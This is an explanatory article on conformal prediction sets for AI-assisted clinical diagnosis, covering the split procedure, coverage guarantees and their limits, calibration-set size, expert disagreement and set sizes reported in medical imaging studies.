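# Conformal prediction sets for clinical diagnosis and their use by clinicians

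## What is a conformal prediction set and how is one made?

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible diagnoses for one patient, which a statistical procedure builds from an AI classifier's output. The user picks a rate in advance, say 90%, and the procedure makes the lists long enough that, on average, at least that share of patients have their recorded diagnosis on their list. The procedure works with any classifier and needs no theory of how diseases or images vary, but it does need a batch of labelled cases from patients like those it will serve. The idea dates from the 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to skin photographs, microscope slides and medical scans.

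*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who sees patients remotely. A patient uploads a photograph of a skin condition, and a computer vision model analyses it. Usually the doctor gets one label with a confidence figure, such as "melanoma, 48%". With a prediction set, the doctor gets "melanoma or nevus" (a nevus is an ordinary mole) and knows that sets made this way contain the recorded diagnosis for 90% of patients. The single label with its percentage would be more informative if the doctor could trust the percentage.

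### Why the percentage may be wrong

A neural network that classifies images ends in a layer that produces one raw number per diagnosis. A formula called softmax raises the constant e to the power of each number, then divides each result by the total of the results, which gives values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Softmax does not guarantee that the network is right in 80% of the cases where it outputs 0.80, even though these values look like probabilities.

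Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, explain this with weather forecasts. Suppose a service gives a 70 to 80% chance of rain on 50 days of the year. The forecasts are about right if it rains on 38 of those days, but unreliable if it rains on only 20. For classifiers, researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

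*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. It also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by one constant before the softmax step. The constant is chosen using held-out cases. Scaling changes the confidence in each diagnosis but not the order of the diagnoses. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reported that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and that a network's architecture was a major factor in calibration.

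Medical classifiers still benefit from recalibration. In *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026), temperature scaling reduced a network's expected calibration error from 5.18% to 0.91%. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports reductions of 85 to 95% on images of cervical cells for every architecture tested. In *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, May, Caton and Dondio (2026) also improved the calibration of melanoma classifiers by adding transformed images to the training data.

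A doctor who reads "melanoma, 48%" cannot tell from that number alone whether 48 in 100 such cases would be melanoma. Temperature scaling helps a lot, and anyone who wants to show probabilities should probably use it. But calibration error is an average over many predictions on one test set, so a low value doesn't guarantee good calibration on the next batch of patients. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) similarly criticize uncertainty estimates for neural networks in general as heuristics.

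Conformal prediction leaves the network's individual scores uncorrected and uses held-out cases to find how low the score for the recorded diagnosis tends to fall. That level becomes the threshold for including a diagnosis in the prediction set.

### The procedure

Split conformal prediction is the version in general use. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain its four steps using a simple score in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

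1. Choose the error rate α, the share of misses one is willing to accept, and set aside n labelled cases that the network did not see in training. These cases are the calibration set.
2. For each of them compute a score, 1 − p(true label), where p is the network's softmax value for the diagnosis on record. A score near 0 means the network put nearly all its weight on that diagnosis. A score near 1 means it put hardly any there.
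3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". This score is the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, compute 1 − p for every possible diagnosis. Every diagnosis that scores at or below the cutoff goes on the list.

Coverage is the share of patients whose recorded diagnosis is on their list, and the target is 1 − α. If pathologists mislabel a certain kind of lesion, coverage is still measured against the label they recorded.

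"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies, while a calibration set is the batch of cases used to set the cutoff. A network can have a good calibration set even if its probabilities are badly calibrated.

Take a small example with invented numbers: 19 skin photographs in the calibration set and α = 0.1. Then (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so the cutoff is the 18th smallest score. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.49, 0.58, 0.67, 0.78 and 0.93. The 18th is 0.78. A diagnosis therefore makes the list if the network gives it at least 0.22. Three new patients arrive, and the network distributes its weight over five diagnoses:

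| | Easy patient | Ambiguous patient | Hard patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Melanoma | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Benign keratosis | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Actinic keratosis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| List at 90% | nevus | melanoma, nevus | melanoma, nevus, benign keratosis |
| List at 95% | nevus | melanoma, nevus, benign keratosis | all five |

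The last row uses a stricter target, α = 0.05. The formula now gives position 19, which raises the cutoff to 0.93, so the list includes any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.07. The easy patient's list does not change. The hard patient's list now contains every possible diagnosis, so it includes the correct one but does not help the doctor narrow the options.

At α = 0.01, the cutoff would be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist. By convention the cutoff is then infinite, so every patient gets the full list. A 99% target needs at least 99 calibration cases, a 95% target at least 19 and a 90% target at least 9. These are minimums, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 500.

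If the network gave each of the five diagnoses a probability of 0.20, none would reach 0.22 and the list at 90% would be empty, even though such a patient is harder to diagnose than any in the table. The simple score in step 2 causes this problem, and other scores avoid it.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is by counting. A twentieth patient arrives, whose recorded diagnosis is not yet known. That diagnosis has a score, just as the recorded diagnoses of the 19 calibration patients do. If the new patient comes from the same stream as the other 19, the new score has a 1 in 20 chance of taking each rank among the 20 scores, from smallest to largest.

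The list contains the recorded diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis's score is at or below the cutoff, which is the 18th smallest calibration score. Leaving ties aside, this happens when at most 17 calibration scores are below the new score, which puts it among the 18 smallest of the 20 scores. The chance of this is 18 in 20, or 90%.

We can reason about the score of the correct diagnosis without knowing which diagnosis it is, because step 4 applies the same comparison to every candidate, including the correct one.

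The same count explains the n+1 in the formula. With 10 calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula gives the 10th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to take any of 11 ranks, so the chance that it falls in the lowest 10 is 91%. Using the 9th smallest score would cover 9 of the 10 calibration cases, but the chance of covering the new one would be only 9 in 11, or 82%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that, in general, coverage without ties is exactly ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1). This is never below the target and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1), which is a fifth of a percentage point for 500 calibration cases. Ties between scores can only increase coverage.

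Many statisticians prefer to describe the list in terms of p-values. A p-value measures how surprising an observation would be if some hypothesis were true. For each candidate diagnosis, it is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's, plus one, divided by n+1. For the ambiguous patient above, melanoma scores 0.52. Four calibration scores are at least that large, so its p-value is 5/20 = 0.25. Nevus gets 0.20, benign keratosis 0.10 and basal cell carcinoma 0.05. Keeping the diagnoses whose p-value is above α = 0.1 gives the same list as before. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) state the hypothesis being tested in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*: the calibration cases and the new patient, with the candidate diagnosis filled in, could equally well have come in any order. The list contains every diagnosis for which the data do not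 rule this out.

The 90% is an average over patients and possible calibration sets, so the chance that the prediction set contains the true diagnosis may be higher or lower for a particular patient.

Mehrtens and colleagues tested average coverage on real images, using a different score from the one above. They trained five networks to tell seven skin conditions apart, with an accuracy of about 78%, and calibrated each one ten times on 500 randomly chosen images. They did the same, with 1,000 calibration images, for networks that detect tumour tissue on microscope slides. Average coverage held in both tasks on test images from the same source, as expected from the theorem.

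### What exchangeability demands

The proof's only assumption is the step "no reason to land in one place more than in another." This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that the joint probability of the calibration cases and the new case is the same whatever order they are in. For example, if 20 patient files were shuffled with the dates removed, and no one could tell from the files which patient came last, the assumption would be reasonable.

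Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool, such as one clinic's files for a year. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, since the cases may depend on one another as long as the dependence is symmetric. It also doesn't require the distribution to have any particular shape. If a clinic calibrates on this year's patients and then buys a new camera, cases photographed with the new camera may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases.

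The calibration cases must also be new to the network. A network usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so reusing them makes the scores too small and the cutoff too low, and the prediction sets then miss the true diagnosis more often than planned. The overlap can be hard to spot when one patient contributes many images. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) tests four networks on brain scans, first with each patient kept entirely in training or testing, and then with the data split by image, which can put slices of the same brain in both. For ResNet50, the expected calibration error was 0.0321 with the split by patient and 0.0034 with the split by image. The study did not build prediction sets, but the same problem applies to them, so a hospital should split its data by patient.

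A less obvious mistake is to use the calibration cases twice. Suppose a team compares two trained networks' errors on the calibration set, keeps the better network and then computes the cutoff from the same cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this as an exercise. The guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen network fits those cases slightly better than it fits new ones. The team needs a separate set of cases for the comparison.

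Hullman and colleagues point out that the training data don't have to resemble the calibration cases. So a clinic in one country can take a network trained in another and calibrate it on its own patients.

The coverage guarantee also holds when the network is inaccurate, because the rank argument did not use its accuracy. Suppose the scores were random noise. Each of the five diagnoses would then get onto the list about 90% of the time whatever the photograph showed, and the average list would hold 4.5 of the five. Coverage would still be 90%, but the lists would be worthless. Angelopoulos and Bates use random scores to show that the guarantee always holds while the usefulness of the sets depends on the score. Readers can therefore learn very little about the quality of the underlying AI from its coverage, and have to look at how long the lists are instead.

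### Where the method comes from

In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of conformal prediction. They used support vector machines, classifiers whose decision boundary depends on a small number of training examples, called support vectors. To classify a new example, they gave it each of the two possible labels in turn, refitted the machine each time and counted the support vectors. They used the count for the rejected label to measure confidence in the chosen one. When they tested the method on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 7s in US mail, they typically got confidences of 90 to 95%. They noted that their argument relied only on exchangeability. They were also already applying the method to patient records from a hospital in Scotland.

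Vovk had been a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who wanted to define what makes a finite sequence look random. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the score comes from that earlier work and measures how much one item stands out from the rest. The version with p-values followed in 1999. Glenn Shafer came up with the name "conformal predictor" in 2003, while he and Vovk were writing a book on the subject.

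The early method refits the model for every candidate diagnosis of every new patient, so a thousand patients and five diagnoses require 5,000 rounds of training. This is infeasible for a large neural network. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version, which trains the model once and then only sorts scores. Its drawback is that the calibration cases cannot be used for training. Older papers call the split version "inductive" because it first derives a general rule from the examples and then applies it to new ones.

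Researchers in medical imaging began using conformal prediction around 2020. Mehrtens and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Wieslander and colleagues on images of tissue slides and a 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues on AI assistance for pathologists. *A conformalized learning of a prediction set with applications to medical imaging* (2024) cites two 2022 papers by Lu and colleagues, one on fairness between patient groups and one on ratings of disease severity.

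Prediction sets appeal to medicine partly because doctors already think in lists. A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and the doctor works through it with further questions and tests. A prediction set can be used in much the same way. Bellotti and Zhao imagine a patient who may have one of four diseases, A to D, and whose set is {B, D}. The doctor would next order the test that separates B from D, which the label "B" alone would not have prompted. Hullman and colleagues add that a set directs attention to a few named possibilities, when a doctor with little time per patient might otherwise think first of whatever turned up in recent cases.

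A doctor has some sense of which condition on a differential diagnosis is most likely, whereas a bare prediction set gives no order or weights. Doctors also keep an unlikely condition on the list when missing it would be disastrous. The procedure above doesn't account for how serious a condition is, so it applies the same cutoff to a melanoma as to a mole.

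## What does 95% coverage promise about a single patient?

The 95% guarantee is an average over patients and calibration sets, and it refers only to the recorded label. It is therefore weaker than a 95% probability that this patient's diagnosis is on the list, which is how a doctor would naturally read a single prediction set.

### Coverage for patients with the same features

Statisticians use the term marginal coverage for the average over all patients. Let X stand for a patient's features, such as a photograph and an age, Y for the recorded diagnosis and C(X) for the prediction set. Marginal coverage of 95% means that

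P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.95

when the patient is a random draw from the population. The doctor would prefer conditional coverage, which holds the features fixed at a value x and requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.95

for practically every x. In other words, of all patients with exactly these features, at least 95% have their diagnosis in the set.

Suppose the network's probabilities for the three invented skin patients from the previous section were exactly right. At the 90% target, the easy patient's set would contain the correct diagnosis 94% of the time, the ambiguous patient's 89% and the hard patient's only 76%. The last figure is the sum of the probabilities of the three diagnoses in the hard patient's set. All three sets come from the same cutoff and carry the same 90% label. Nobody can calculate these figures for real patients, because the true probabilities are unknown.

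The gap can be much wider. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that always cover group A and never cover group B have 90% marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts how far each patient's blood pressure will fall. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for everyone under 25.

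An empty set is an extreme case, because a doctor who sees one knows that it has missed the diagnosis, whatever the coverage target was. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) built sets for small images of cervical cells. At an 80% target, the simple score from the previous section produced some empty sets with all three of their networks.

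### Why no method can guarantee it for everyone

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that conditional coverage without assumptions is possible only with nearly useless sets. Suppose a method achieves 95% conditional coverage for every possible population, and the features are so detailed that no two patients share them, as with photographs. Then for almost every patient, each possible diagnosis, however implausible, has at least a 95% chance of being in the set. With five possible diagnoses, the set contains at least 4.75 of them on average, which is no fewer than random scores would give.

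The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues adds a few imaginary patients to the population. For example, a photograph might show an obvious mole, for which basal cell carcinoma is an unlikely diagnosis. In an imaginary second population, otherwise identical to the real one, one patient in a million has exactly this photograph and has basal cell carcinoma. Everyone with this photograph in the second population has the carcinoma, so the method must list it for them at least 95% of the time.

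The method learns about the population only from its labelled cases. If it has 500 of them, there is a 99.95% chance that none is an added patient, and then nothing in the data distinguishes the two populations. The method must therefore list the carcinoma for this mole in the real population too, with a probability of almost 95%. The argument holds however rare the added patients are, so the probability must in fact reach 95%. The same argument works for any photograph, any diagnosis and any population with such detailed features, so a method cannot keep its lists short for straightforward diseases and lengthen them only for difficult ones.

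Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% marginal coverage. Predictions then miss the true value for at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if those patients all belong to one group that contains 10% of the population, they make up only 5% of that group. For numerical predictions, such as a fall in blood pressure, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this crude one, which produces extremely wide intervals.

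These results rule out a guarantee, but coverage may still be good for most patients if the network's probabilities are accurate. Stronger guarantees require extra input. Statisticians can choose the important groups in advance and calibrate for each, or assume that patients with similar features have similar risks. Under that assumption, coverage for individual patients can approach the target as the data grow. A hospital can also count how often the sets miss the correct diagnosis among its own test patients, but only in groups large enough to give a stable percentage.

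### Sets described as "personalized"

Some medical papers overstate the coverage guarantee. Hullman and colleagues cite Banerji and colleagues (2023) and Garcia-Galindo and colleagues (2023) as applied papers that describe the method as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty. Jessica Hullman had earlier listed such errors in a blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. The post quotes a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that notes that every patient is unique and objects that ordinary AI development aims at accuracy across a population. The commentary recommends conformal prediction as the remedy, but the coverage guarantee is also a statement about a population.

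The mistake is easy to make because the list depends on the patient's own photograph, even though the 95% is not specific to that patient. Hullman and colleagues compare it to a common misreading of confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, but even researchers often read the 95% as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value.

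The simplest version of conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, but other versions give guarantees for particular groups or diagnoses. The blog post also criticizes sceptics who dismiss conformal prediction for having only a marginal guarantee.

### One calibration set for many patients

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital collects one set, computes one cutoff and applies it to every later patient. If the calibration cases happened to be unusually easy, the cutoff is too low and coverage stays below the target until someone recalibrates.

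Statisticians know exactly how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Suppose the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, and let k be the cutoff's rank among the n calibration scores. The coverage of a fixed calibration set is the share of future patients whose recorded diagnosis scores at or below the cutoff. Replace every score by the share of the population with a lower score. The n calibration scores then become random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the kth smallest of them. This quantity follows a Beta distribution, one of a family of distributions for values between 0 and 1:

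coverage of one fixed calibration set ~ Beta(k, n+1−k).

Its mean is p = k/(n+1), the average coverage from the previous section, and its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)/(n+2)). As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the usual guarantee controls only the mean, while the lower tail of the distribution determines how often a hospital gets a bad calibration. For a 90% target, the formula gives:

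| Calibration cases | Rank of the cutoff | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

If a hundred hospitals each calibrated on 10 cases, their average coverage would meet the target, but about twenty of them would have coverage below 85%. With the 500 cases from the previous section, the standard deviation of coverage across hospitals is 1.3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates more cautiously suggest about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

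In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) checked this on microscope images of colon tissue. Their network sorts small image patches into nine tissue types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They trained it on 10,000 patches and divided the rest into two pools. They made many separate calibration sets of 10 to 200 patches from one pool and used the other to measure the coverage that each set produced, against a target of 90%.

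With 10 patches, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, which is close to what theory predicts. The cutoff is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% only if all ten patches come from the lowest-scoring 85% of the population. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 200 patches, coverage no longer fell below 85%.

Their main objection is to the claim that conformal prediction works with a calibration set of any size. They argue that this holds only for a hospital that keeps recalibrating on fresh cases, which they consider infeasible in clinical practice. For a hospital that calibrates once, they recommend a different guarantee, which Vovk proved in 2012. The hospital chooses an error rate α̃ that is somewhat higher than α but still tolerable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set it draws then gives coverage of at least 1 − α̃. Here δ is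 the probability of at most ⌊α(m+1) − 1⌋ misses among m independent cases when each is a miss with probability α̃, and the brackets mean "round down".

For α = 0.1, α̃ = 0.15 and m = 50, δ is the probability of at most 4 misses in 50 cases, which is 11%. The last column of the table lists these values of δ. A hospital with 200 calibration cases can therefore be 98.5% sure that its coverage is at least 85%.

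A hospital can also use the formula in reverse to set a stricter target. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, a hospital with 1,000 calibration cases should aim for about 91.5%, and one with 50 cases for about 96%. With fewer than 29 cases, it can be this sure only by listing every diagnosis for every patient. To be equally sure of at least 95% coverage, it needs at least 59 cases, compared with 19 for the average guarantee.

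Kladny and colleagues conclude that the guarantee for a fixed calibration set is useful only when that set is very large. This seems too pessimistic for a hospital that aims for 90% coverage and can accept 85%, since 200 calibration cases are enough. Their warning matters more for rare diseases, where 200 confirmed cases may not exist. The formula also assumes independent cases. Two hundred patches from ten patients carry less information than patches from 200 patients, so coverage can vary more than the table suggests.

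A hospital that audits its coverage also has to allow for chance in which patients it tests. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) distinguishes this from chance in the calibration set, which determines the true coverage. With 500 calibration cases and 200 test patients, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points around 90%, so a result of 87% would be no reason for alarm.

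### When experts disagree about the diagnosis

All these percentages refer to the recorded diagnosis, which is often an opinion because confirming what the patient has may require an invasive or expensive test. When several experts disagree about a case, the data set usually keeps only the most common answer.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured how this simplification affects coverage. They used 1,949 dermatology cases, each with up to six photographs, and a network that chooses among 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had given a ranked differential diagnosis for each case. The researchers gave a condition 1 point for a first place, half a point for a second place and so on, then scaled the points into weights that add up to 1. If only one dermatologist reviewed a case and ranked eczema first and psoriasis second, eczema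 would get a weight of 0.67 and psoriasis 0.33, but the recorded label would be eczema alone. A set containing only eczema would then cover the recorded label but just 67% of the expert weight.

The researchers calibrated on the recorded labels with a target of 73%, close to the share of cases in which the network's top three conditions included the label. The resulting sets covered only 62% of the expert weight on average. One set left out melanoma, which the experts had named as a possibility.

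Stutz and colleagues address this by drawing ten labels at random for every calibration case, in proportion to the weights, and computing the cutoff from all of them. Average coverage of the expert weight then reached 73%, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. They can prove coverage of only 1 − 2α, which is 46% here, because ten copies of the same patient are not exchangeable with one new patient. The coverage they observed was close to 1 − α, and they recover a guarantee close to that level by setting aside part of the calibration data for a correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) approaches the same problem with e-values, an alternative to p-values that is easier to average.

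Hagos and colleagues compared prediction sets with experts' labels for images of Pap smears taken at a hospital in rural Kenya. Each of four experts gave one label to every image in a test set of 438. The researchers reduced the label categories to four: normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and artefact. Agreement among the experts was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then built prediction sets with three networks and three scores.

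At a 95% target, the sets contained the majority label for 89 to 98% of images, depending on the network and score. All three networks fell short of 95% with the simple score. One possible reason is that high-grade abnormalities made up 9% of the test images but only 4% of the calibration images. The sets matched the experts' individual answers much less closely. Across all the targets tested, only about a third of the sets listed exactly the labels the four experts had given. At the 95% target, the average set missed 21 to 32% of the experts' labels, and 18 to 37% of its entries were labels no expert had chosen.

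Hagos and colleagues conclude that the extra labels could mislead doctors. Requiring an exact match is a harsh test, though, because conformal prediction does not guarantee one, and a label chosen by one expert counts as much as a label chosen by all four. Still, the results show that a doctor should not read a prediction set as a summary of what experts would consider plausible.

Expert opinion can be wrong, so prediction sets that cover more of it do not necessarily cover more of the actual diseases. A hospital can calibrate on biopsy results where they exist, and coverage then refers to the biopsy result. But doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so a cutoff computed from biopsied patients may not suit other patients.

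## How large are the sets, and what makes them smaller?

A method can reach any coverage target by including enough diagnoses in each set, so its usefulness depends on how small its sets are. The usual measures are the average number of diagnoses per set and the share of sets with exactly one diagnosis (singletons). Sets should also be smaller for clear cases and larger for ambiguous ones. Researchers check this by measuring coverage separately for sets of each size.

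### Three ways to score a diagnosis

Most medical studies use one of three scores. Number a patient's diagnoses from most to least likely, so that p₁ is the largest probability. The diagnosis in position k then gets the score

- LAC: 1 − pₖ
- APS: p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ
- RAPS: p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ + λ · max(0, k − k_reg)

LAC, the least ambiguous classifier, is the simple score from the first section. It keeps every diagnosis whose probability is above a fixed threshold, the same for all patients. If the network's probabilities are right, no other score reaches the same coverage with shorter lists on average. Each entry adds one to the total length and its own probability to the coverage, so taking the most probable entries across all patients reaches the target coverage with the fewest entries. As a result, coverage is lower for hard patients, and was only 76% for the invented hard patient in the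 earlier sections.

Adaptive prediction sets (APS) adds up the probabilities of the diagnoses, starting with the most likely, and stops at the cutoff. If the probabilities were exactly correct, sets totaling 90% would include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time for every kind of patient, and the hard patient would get four diagnoses. Real networks are least reliable about unlikely diagnoses, and APS may have to include many of them to reach the cutoff. Regularized APS (RAPS) adds a penalty λ for every position after k_reg, which keeps unlikely diagnoses out of the set. The user chooses λ and k_reg.

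In this example, the network gives a patient's four possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. The example uses λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 1. Each score needs its own cutoff from the calibration set, and the cutoffs below are invented.

| Diagnosis | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
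| D | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Cutoff | | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Prediction set | | A, B | A, B, C | A, B |

APS in this plain form scores confident, correct predictions as bad fits. If the network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99, the score is also 0.99. Many such easy patients push the cutoff towards 1, which lengthens the lists for everyone else. The usual remedy is to multiply the candidate's own probability by a random number between 0 and 1 before adding it to the probabilities of the diagnoses ranked above it. If that number is 0.5, diagnosis B scores 0.55 + (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.675.

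Randomizing the score can make the sets much smaller. *A conformalized learning of a prediction set with applications to medical imaging* compared scores on OrganAMNIST, a collection of 58,850 small CT images that each show one of 11 abdominal organs. At a 90% target, plain APS listed 4.1 organs on average and the randomized version 2.3, with slightly higher coverage. The drawback is that the same scan can get different lists on two runs. Randomized RAPS also averaged 2.3, because its penalty helps mainly when there are very many classes. The study's own method trains a second network to predict a separate cutoff for each image, then corrects those cutoffs using calibration data. Its sets were only slightly smaller, averaging 2.8 organs at a 95% target, compared with 3.0 for randomized RAPS.

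### Set sizes in medical studies

Eye2Gene is an AI system that predicts from eye scans which of 63 genes is causing a patient's inherited retinal disease. Pontikos, Woof and colleagues (2025), in *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, tried three conformal methods and kept the one with the smallest sets. At a 90% target, coverage was 90.5%, and the average set held 8.1 genes, ruling out about 55 of the 63.

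A set of eight genes is reasonably small for such a hard task. Eight specialists each looked at one scan from each of 50 patients and named five possible genes per scan from a list of 36. They included the right gene 29.5% of the time, while Eye2Gene's top five, chosen from all 63 genes, included it for 76% of the same scans. Pontikos and colleagues expect doctors to use the system mainly to decide on and interpret genetic tests, and a shortlist is useful for that.

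Sets can be much less informative when labelled data are scarce. Narendra, Panda and Maurya (2026), in *Towards Reliable Few-Shot Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models via Conformal Prediction*, started from foundation models, which are large networks that developers have already trained on huge collections of microscope slides. They fitted a small classifier on top, using only 1, 5 or 10 labelled images per class. These are the results for one of the models, called UNI, with ten images per class and a 90% target:

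| Task | Score | Coverage | Average size | Correct singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cells, 21 classes | LAC | 89% | 10.2 | 3% |
| | APS | 94% | 12.6 | 2% |
| | RAPS | 90% | 11.1 | 2% |
| Gastric tissue, 9 classes | LAC | 90% | 3.2 | 14% |
| | APS | 98% | 5.0 | 4% |
| | RAPS | 93% | 3.7 | 10% |

Narendra and colleagues conclude that LAC is the best of the three. Its sets are the smallest, but APS's sets are larger partly because APS overshot the coverage target. When they raised LAC's target to 95%, its gastric sets grew to 4.2 classes, closer to the 5.0 that APS needed for 98% coverage. Their figures for the order within the sets are harder to trust, because they report that the correct tissue type comes first in 37% of LAC sets and 24% of APS sets, although both scores keep the network's order.

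Classifier quality affected set size more than the choice of conformal score did. With one labelled image per class, LAC sets contained an average of 17.1 of the 21 cervical cell types, only slightly fewer than the 18.9 expected from random scores. Adding nine images per class shrank the average set by seven types, while switching conformal scores changed it by at most two or three.

### What a small average can hide

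Tuning a method for small sets can defeat its purpose. Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, also used OrganAMNIST, with a network that classified 93.2% of test images correctly. When they chose the RAPS penalty that made the average set smallest, coverage was 93.2%, above their 90% target, and the average set size was 1.00. But only 10 of the 17,778 test images got sets with more than one organ, and only six of those sets contained the right one.

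Octadion and colleagues describe the resulting 60% coverage as a safety gap on uncertain scans, but ten sets are too few to estimate coverage. It is more worrying that the network misclassified about 1,200 images and gave nearly all of them a single label, with no warning. The network's accuracy was already above the coverage target, so the smallest sets that met the target contained only its top answer.

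Their remedy is to choose the penalty that brings coverage closest to the target in the worst-covered size group. In every variation they tried on this dataset, the procedure chose λ = 0, which removes the penalty and turns RAPS back into APS. In the main experiment, 1,244 images then got sets with more than one organ, the average set size rose to 1.09, and overall coverage rose to 95.7%, with at least 94% in every size group. This is a good result for a 9% increase in average size, but it supports dropping the penalty more than it supports the new way of tuning it. On a second dataset, with nine types of colon tissue, coverage in the worst group was 88%.

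In the same experiment, LAC had only 80.5% coverage, and 18% of its sets were empty. Chance cannot explain a shortfall of almost ten points, since the researchers had 6,491 images for tuning and calibration. They took these images from one part of the dataset and the test images from another. *A conformalized learning of a prediction set with applications to medical imaging* pooled the same two parts and split them at random, and its coverage with plain APS was 89.9%. The two parts probably differ, which would mean the calibration and test images were not exchangeable.

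Mehrtens and colleagues also measured coverage by set size on their skin images. Coverage was above the target for singletons (sets with one diagnosis) and varied considerably between the other sizes. The coverage guarantee does not apply to each set size separately, which matters a great deal if a clinic wants to act on singletons without a doctor's review.

### Smaller sets without retraining

Test-time augmentation can make the sets smaller without retraining the network, which is useful for a hospital that cannot retrain its own. In 2025, MIT's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* described work on this method by Divya Shanmugam and colleagues. They make several versions of each image by cropping, flipping or zooming, run the network on all of them and combine the predictions. They use some of the labelled images to learn the best way of combining predictions,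 and the rest for calibration. On standard image-classification benchmarks, this made the sets 10 to 30% smaller and kept the guarantee intact. The gain in accuracy outweighed the effect of having fewer calibration images.

The reduction in set size could be different on medical scans. If Eye2Gene got the same reduction, its average list would shrink from 8.1 genes to between 5.7 and 7.3. But Eye2Gene already averages the predictions of 15 networks and several scans per patient, so its lists would probably shrink less. *LATA* (2026) reports smaller sets from another method that needs no retraining. It tested LAC, APS and RAPS on nine medical tasks, with three models that link images to text.

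### What a set adds to a single label

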